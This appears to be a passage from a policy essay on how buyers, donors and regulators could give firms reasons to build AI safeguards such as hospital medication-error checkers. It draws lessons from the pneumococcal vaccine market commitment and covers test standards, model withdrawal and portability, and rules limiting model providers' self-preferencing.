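By 2016 countries were receiving more than 160 million doses a year, enough for over 50 million children. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives, but they acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment. Their nearest comparison is the rotavirus vaccine, which the same countries introduced at around the same time without such a commitment. Coverage in those countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised against pneumococcus. However, the two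 vaccines differ in other ways, and all three economists helped to design the scheme.

The final evaluation by Gavi, the alliance that ran the commitment, was more mixed. The commitment increased supply and probably coverage, though demand might have been high anyway. Gavi found no evidence that the commitment had sped up research on new vaccines. There were serious shortages in the first three or four years, and manufacturers competed little on price. An earlier review, Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*, also credited other vaccine programmes and a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization.

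The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières objects mainly to who got the money. According to MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the fund, and the Serum Institute of India, the first manufacturer from a developing country, received 5%. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, so the obstacle was price rather than a lack of research. The designers also set the $3.50 price without knowing what a dose cost to make.

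Kremer and colleagues reply that offering too little is a much worse mistake than offering too much. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4% risk that the manufacturers would refuse the lower price, though the exact figure depends on how else the donors would have used the savings. They also concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less than $3.50, since both kept supplying at $2.90. So the donors may well have overpaid for something that was still worth buying. Similarly, offering $0.7m a year for the checker instead of $0.6m is worthwhile for a public buyer if it makes the firm about 8% more likely to build it.

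The vaccine scheme worked best at getting more of a known product to the people who needed it. That is encouraging for medication checkers, which need no scientific breakthrough. But the donors could sign ten-year contracts because nobody expected a general-purpose medicine to replace the vaccine within months. A ten-year promise to buy checkers could leave hospitals paying for them long after better models made them unnecessary.

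### What a buyer of safeguards could specify

One solution is for the buyer to pay for safe summaries, however a firm achieves them. Firms would still have a reason to build a checker now, because those that wait would not be paid until a suitable model arrives. But the buyer would also be paying firms that had only upgraded to a new model, so the scheme needs an end date. If it ran for two years regardless of which models were released, the payment would have to be about $0.65m a year, so the buyer could spend up to $1.3m per firm.

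The buyer must be able to check whether a tool meets the standard. A hospital group could require fewer than one wrong dose in 500 summaries. If the true rate were one in 500, a set of 1,500 summaries would contain no wrong doses only about 5% of the time, so a clean run of that length is good evidence that the tool meets the standard. A pharmacist spending ten minutes on each summary would need 250 hours to check them all. The contract should also limit false alarms, because a checker could catch every error by flagging every line. To test for omissions, testers need clinician-validated cases, which they would have to keep secret and run again whenever the firm changed its model.

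A firm will focus on whatever the contract measures, so a buyer that counts only wrong doses may get a tool that misses allergies. Incident reports from wards would help show whether real errors had fallen along with test scores.

Verification may need public money most. In the example, errors cost the hospital itself $1m a year, so it would gain by paying the $0.6m if it could trust the test. techUK describes procurement as one of the most important points of control over AI, because most organisations buy AI rather than build it. A public body that tested checkers and published the results could turn that buying power into a reason for firms to build them, without subsidising the firms.

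### Making a safeguard outlast its model

Zhang and colleagues found that providers typically withdraw a model about 16 months after release, with roughly five months' notice. A firm planning a $2m checker would want a commitment from providers, because these figures only describe past practice.

The same formula can include withdrawals as well as releases. Suppose only 0.4 releases a year would make the hospital checker redundant, but the provider also withdraws the underlying model every 16 months on average, or 0.75 times a year. If the checker works only with that model, it is worth 2/(0.1 + 0.4 + 0.75), or $1.6m, to the firm, so the firm won't build it. The table shows the effects of two remedies.

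| Arrangement | Value to the firm | Net of the $2m cost |
|---|---|---|
| Works with one model, withdrawn after 16 months | $1.60m | −$0.40m |
| Works with one model, supported for four years | $2.67m | $0.67m |
| Portable, keeps 80% of its value at each withdrawal | $3.08m | $1.08m |
| Portable and supported for four years | $3.64m | $1.64m |

Either portability or longer support for the model is enough by itself to make the checker worth building, but longer support adds only about half as much once the checker is portable. The firm could pay for long-term support through a higher fee, since the provider has to keep computers running for a shrinking number of customers. Long-term support could keep hospitals on an old model when a safer one is available, so the contract should let the firm leave early.

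Even when a safeguard is portable, users need enough notice before a provider withdraws a model. If a hospital needs three months to validate a replacement, five months' notice is enough. With two months' notice, it would spend a month either without the tool or using a model it had not validated.

Portability comes from design choices. Tewari mentions keeping data and workflow software separate from the model, making it possible to change vendors, and not making the work depend heavily on one model's behaviour. For the checker, this means reading drugs and doses from both the draft and the hospital's records in a standard format. A common interface ensures that a new model will connect, but the model might still describe allergies in words the checker doesn't recognise. The firm therefore also needs to test the finished summary regardless of which model wrote it.

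Such a design costs money and can reduce quality, because the firm has to build and test an extra layer of software and may have to give up features that only one provider offers. Tewari's threshold for upgrade capture is one way to judge whether the flexibility justifies these drawbacks. A portable drafting tool can also adopt the next model sooner, which may shorten the checker's useful life, but this doesn't hurt patients if the new model actually prevents the errors.

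Governments can pay for portability when they buy AI. In December 2026 Britain awarded the first contracts in a £180m scheme that makes the state an early customer of AI start-ups. A £3.1m contract went to the defence technology company Arondite so that the armed forces can switch between suppliers' AI models without replacing the underlying systems (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026). A hospital group could include the same requirement in its contracts.

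Changing the model tests a promise of portability. If a checker cost $2m to build, and restoring its old error rate after a change costs $0.4m, about 80% of its value has survived. Firms could report that figure each time a model is withdrawn, and buyers would soon learn which designs were portable.

### Should governments limit what model providers can sell?

A specialist may also decide not to invest because it expects the provider to copy its product. Leyden cites a theoretical paper by Choi, Kim and Mukherjee in which a platform's ability to observe and imitate its sellers deters them from entering the market. Model providers could have a similar advantage if they can see how specialists use their models. A specialist that has spent months learning which errors matter to hospitals would not want to pass that knowledge to a future competitor.

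The European Union's Digital Markets Act of 2022 forbids the large platforms it calls gatekeepers from giving "any form of differentiated or preferential treatment" to their own products. An American bill, introduced in 2021 and again in 2026, would stop platforms from using business customers' non-public data to compete with them. Some politicians would go further and ban platforms from competing with their business customers at all.

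Hagiu, Teh and Wright (2022) use an economic model to compare these approaches in *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?* In the model, an outright ban can leave consumers worse off even if the platform would otherwise copy products and favour its own, partly because the platform's own product gives other sellers a reason to keep their prices down. In the cases they consider most realistic, preventing imitation and favouritism works better than a ban.

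Economists disagree about how often a platform does harm by competing with its own sellers. Etro (2023), in *e-Commerce platforms and self-preferencing*, surveys recent theory and concludes that the conditions for harmful entry are rarely met. A marketplace earns commission on its sellers' products, so when those sellers compete with one another, it gains from replacing them only if its own version serves customers better. A model provider that charges specialists by usage has some of the same reason not to drive them out. Bedre-Defolie and Anderson, in *Online trade platforms*, set out conditions under which a platform that also sells its own products can harm both consumers and sellers. But these theories cover only buyers and sellers, so they leave out the effects on patients, who are neither.

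The strongest objection to limiting providers is that a free safeguard may reach more people. In the earlier example, a specialist's checker caught 32 of a hospital's 40 wrong doses a year, 20 from misread tables and 12 from late changes. If only 20 hospitals buy it, it prevents 640 errors a year. Suppose a free check built into the provider's model catches the same 20 misread tables per hospital and none of the late changes, but reaches 100 hospitals. It would prevent 2,000 errors a year, so patients as a group would be better off even if it drove the specialist out of business. Protecting the specialist would be better only if its checker would otherwise reach at least 63 of the 100 hospitals.

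The 20 hospitals that had the better, late-change checker would still each lose protection against 12 errors. A grant or purchase commitment to keep that checker going would be a better way to prevent this than banning the provider's free check.

Rules against copying and favouritism look more promising. A regulator could bar providers from using specialists' confidential data to design competing products. It could also require them to give specialists the same prices, technical access and notice of new models as their own product teams get. Early access to a new model would be especially useful, because a firm could test its safeguards on it before the provider retired the old one. Providers would bear most of the cost, because they would have to keep teams separate and give up some sales, but they might pass part of it on through higher fees.

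But copying is hard to prove when a product consists largely of prompts that several companies could have written independently. And no competition rule can stop a better general model from making a checker redundant. Leyden found that effects varied widely across markets, which is another reason to start with a few fields. If a regulator began with medicine, it could compare the number of new specialist safeguards there with the number in law or finance. It should also count the errors that reach patients, because a rule could keep many specialist firms in business without making anyone safer.
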